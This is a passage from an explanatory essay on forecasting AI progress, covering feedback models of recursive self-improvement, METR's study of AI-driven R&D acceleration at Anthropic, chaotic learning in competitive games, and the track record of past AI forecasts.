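No real quantity becomes infinite, because some input runs out first and the equation stops applying. But these futures would be hard to tell apart early on. After one year, the highest value in the table is only 18 per cent above the lowest, which is well within the error of most measures of AI.

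This equation is extremely sensitive to ε, but it isn't chaotic. Its values are unbounded, and a system with one smoothly changing variable cannot fold back on itself as chaos requires. In continuous time, chaos needs at least three variables, as in Lorenz's model of a heated fluid. The starting value matters much less than ε. With ε at 0.1, the value becomes infinite after ten years. Starting 1 per cent higher brings that point forward by less than four days, while raising ε by 1 per cent brings it forward by about five weeks. Measuring the feedback more accurately would therefore improve the forecast a great deal.

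Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, tried to estimate the strength of this feedback. In their model, x is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computation to train an equally capable model. Efficiency affects its own growth in two ways. Past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find, and better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then does more of the research. Together, these effects determine how much a 1 per cent rise in efficiency changes the rate of discovery. If the rate rises by more than 1 per cent, ε is positive and progress speeds up even when the number of researchers and computing power stay fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. If the rate rises by less than 1 per cent, growth gradually slows unless people keep adding resources.

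They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores on one scale. From past data, they estimated that algorithmic efficiency and research effort had each roughly tripled every year, so efficiency grew in proportion to research effort. They also estimated that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 6.5 points would have to multiply research effort by 2.7 in turn, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

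To see how close AI was to that threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers had reported that an AI model made them about four times as productive, whereas early in 2025 there was no clear evidence of any gain. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, well below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high, which would make the true return even lower.

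Small changes in the inputs can reverse this conclusion. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be about 17 per cent per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising. They also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has grown tenfold a year instead of threefold. With that figure, and research effort still tripling, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, below the estimated return of 9 per cent. But research effort may recently have grown much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold again.

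An acceleration can also start and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model takes two steps of equal cost and AI speeds up only one. Even if that step becomes free, the total cost falls only by half. Cunningham and colleagues also list inputs that could run short, including computing power for experiments, good training data and human judgement about which ideas to pursue.

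### Measuring the acceleration

In November 2026 METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, the first detailed outside study of this feedback at one company. METR spent 11 weeks working with Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

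*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusions properly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions by saying the details might help others to go faster.

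The feedback equation's forecast is very sensitive to the exact speed-up. If feedback of this kind produced the whole speed-up over the past year, making growth s times as fast, the equation reaches infinity 1/(s − 1) years from now. That is just over six months for a speed-up of 2.9, about 13 months for 1.9, two and a half years for 1.4 and ten years for 1.1. METR made no such calculation, and the assumption that feedback produced the whole speed-up is almost certainly wrong, because staff and computing power were growing too. But anyone who extrapolates the acceleration has to choose a speed-up from this range, and the choice can move the forecast from about six months to ten years.

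METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It said it had little confidence in this conclusion and that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

### Competitors who learn from one another

Farmer also worked on how chaos arises among competitors. This research uses game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do. In rock-paper-scissors, the best strategy against a perfect opponent is to play each move a third of the time. If both players do this, neither can gain by changing, which is called a Nash equilibrium. Economists often assume that players reach this equilibrium.

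In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and Farmer showed that players who learn from experience may never reach equilibrium. They simulated two players of a simple game who gradually shifted towards the moves that had been working best. Under the ordinary rules, the players' strategies circle the equilibrium in a regular pattern. Sato and colleagues then changed the rules so that a tie slightly favoured one player. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (2023) explains that some paths then became chaotic, which Sato and colleagues confirmed by calculating Lyapunov exponents. *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007) points out that this makes it hard for one player to anticipate the other, even in such a simple game.

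Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, asked whether this was a curiosity or the normal case. They created games in which each of two players has 50 possible moves and the payoffs are random numbers that stay fixed during play. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it at each step:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + the move's expected payoff against the opponent's current strategy

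The constant α determines how fast old experience fades. The player then chooses each move with a probability proportional to e^(βQ), where a larger β means a stronger preference for moves with high scores. (This is the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities, with β in place of 1/T.)

Galla and Farmer calculated the Lyapunov exponents of the two players' strategies. The strategies usually settled down when one player's gain was the other's loss and memories were short. When the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long, the strategies usually kept changing, often chaotically, and the chaos could involve so many dimensions that it looked like noise. The players' total payoff also fluctuated, with quiet periods and sudden bursts like those in financial markets. Values of α and β estimated from experiments with people are in or near the chaotic range, although most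 of those experiments used games with few moves.

Later work extended the result to larger and smaller games. *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* (Sanders, Galla and Farmer, 2016) found that the range of settings in which learning settles down shrinks towards nothing as the number of players grows. *Towards a taxonomy of learning dynamics in 2 x 2 games* (2017) found chaos even in games with two players and two moves each, but left open whether real people learn in this way and whether an experiment could detect the chaos.

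The game models behind these results leave out too much to be applied to AI companies, although those companies also compete and learn from one another. Players in the games repeat the same game many times with the same payoffs, whereas a company plans a major AI model at most a few times a year, and each new model changes what is possible and profitable for everyone. There are also few leading companies. To establish that their competition is chaotic, researchers would have to show that companies adjust their strategies by a rule like Galla and Farmer's, with settings in the chaotic range, or measure the growth of small differences directly. Nobody can rerun the industry, and the record of past AI models is far too short to establish chaos.

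In these games, the mix of moves that each player uses becomes chaotic. A company's equivalent might be how it divides its money between larger models and better data, which most AI forecasts don't try to predict. If the companies' strategies did vary chaotically, forecasts of which company will lead in three years would be the first to become less reliable. The best available model could still improve steadily, since several companies pursue the same goal and copy what works. It might also improve in bursts, like the payoffs in Galla and Farmer's games. Those games can't show which would happen, because only the players' experience accumulates from one round to the next.

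### How forecasts have turned out

Past forecasts of AI progress have been both far too optimistic and far too pessimistic. Forecasters therefore cannot simply correct for a consistent bias, as they could if, for example, enthusiasts always exaggerated.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to predict AI progress. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on earlier questions, mostly about politics and economics. They gave a chance of about 2 per cent that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave about 9 per cent. Two companies' systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025. One such surprise proves little about the forecasters' accuracy, but both groups had also underestimated progress on several standard tests of AI.

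In 2020, forecasters on the website Metaculus typically expected the first general AI system in about 50 years. By the end of 2024, the typical forecast was 2031. The question is still open, so nobody can grade either forecast, but such a large revision in four years suggests that the first one was based on very little evidence.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, made errors in the other direction. It described month by month how AI might take over AI research during 2027. It predicted that agents would score 85 per cent on the programming test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75 per cent. Early in 2026, members of the project estimated that the quantities they could measure had moved at roughly 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

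By November 2026, assessments of the *AI 2027* scenario differed depending on what they measured. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concluded from METR's study of Anthropic that the acceleration was several months ahead of the scenario. Naam, using OpenAI's data on real research tasks, concluded that the scenario had greatly overestimated what AI could do by then. Both could be right, since a company can make much faster progress on well-defined tasks while its models still fail at long and messy ones. Cunningham and colleagues expect this gap because AI can improve fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer.

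METR's finding also surprised some people close to the subject. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. In May, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* had reviewed the public evidence and found it too early to tell whether progress was accelerating. That was a reasonable reading at the time. Anthropic had not released the models that made the acceleration clearer, so people inside the company already knew part of what outsiders could not predict.

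In August 2025 METR published a survey of experts and superforecasters on whether the growth rate of effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, would triple by 2029. The median expert put the chance at 20 per cent and the median superforecaster at 8 per cent.

### Unpredictable does not mean unlikely

An inability to predict AI progress does not justify assuming that nothing dramatic will happen soon, though people often make that inference. A forecaster in Hamburg cannot say whether it will rain on a particular day two months from now, but that is no reason to conclude that it will be dry.

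METR's trends can be used to quantify this. The middle trend gives a 48-fold increase over two years, or about 5.6 doublings. Suppose a confident forecaster treats the number of doublings as a bell curve around 5.6 with a standard deviation of 1. The probability of growth of 300-fold or more, as in the fastest trend, is then about 0.4 per cent, and the probability of growth of 13-fold or less, as in the slowest trend, is 3 per cent. If the forecaster is then persuaded that AI progress is much harder to predict and raises the standard deviation to 2, the chance of very slow growth rises to about 18 per cent, but the chance of very fast growth also rises, to 9 per cent, more than twenty times what it was.

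Anyone who stresses how unpredictable AI is should give more weight to both very fast and very slow progress, and less to results near the central forecast or to any detailed month-by-month story. This is a fair objection to treating a scenario such as *AI 2027* as a timetable, but it applies equally to a confident timetable for slow progress.

Feedback can skew the uncertainty towards faster growth. Suppose ε is equally likely to be 0.1 or −0.1, which are equally far from the value for exponential growth. After four years, the table gives 165 for 0.1 and 29 for −0.1, or three times and about half the 55 that exponential growth gives. Bottlenecks skew the uncertainty towards slower growth, because they can hold growth down but cannot speed it up. Farmer and Lafond's evidence that progress over long periods tends to fall slightly short of the trend also supports lower forecasts.

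A sceptic who argues that AI progress will be slow needs evidence that lowers the whole forecast. A shortage of electricity or investment would lower it, as would signs that each new algorithmic improvement takes more experiments than the last. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. A sceptic who expects such obstacles to multiply is also making a forecast and has to defend it with the same kind of data.
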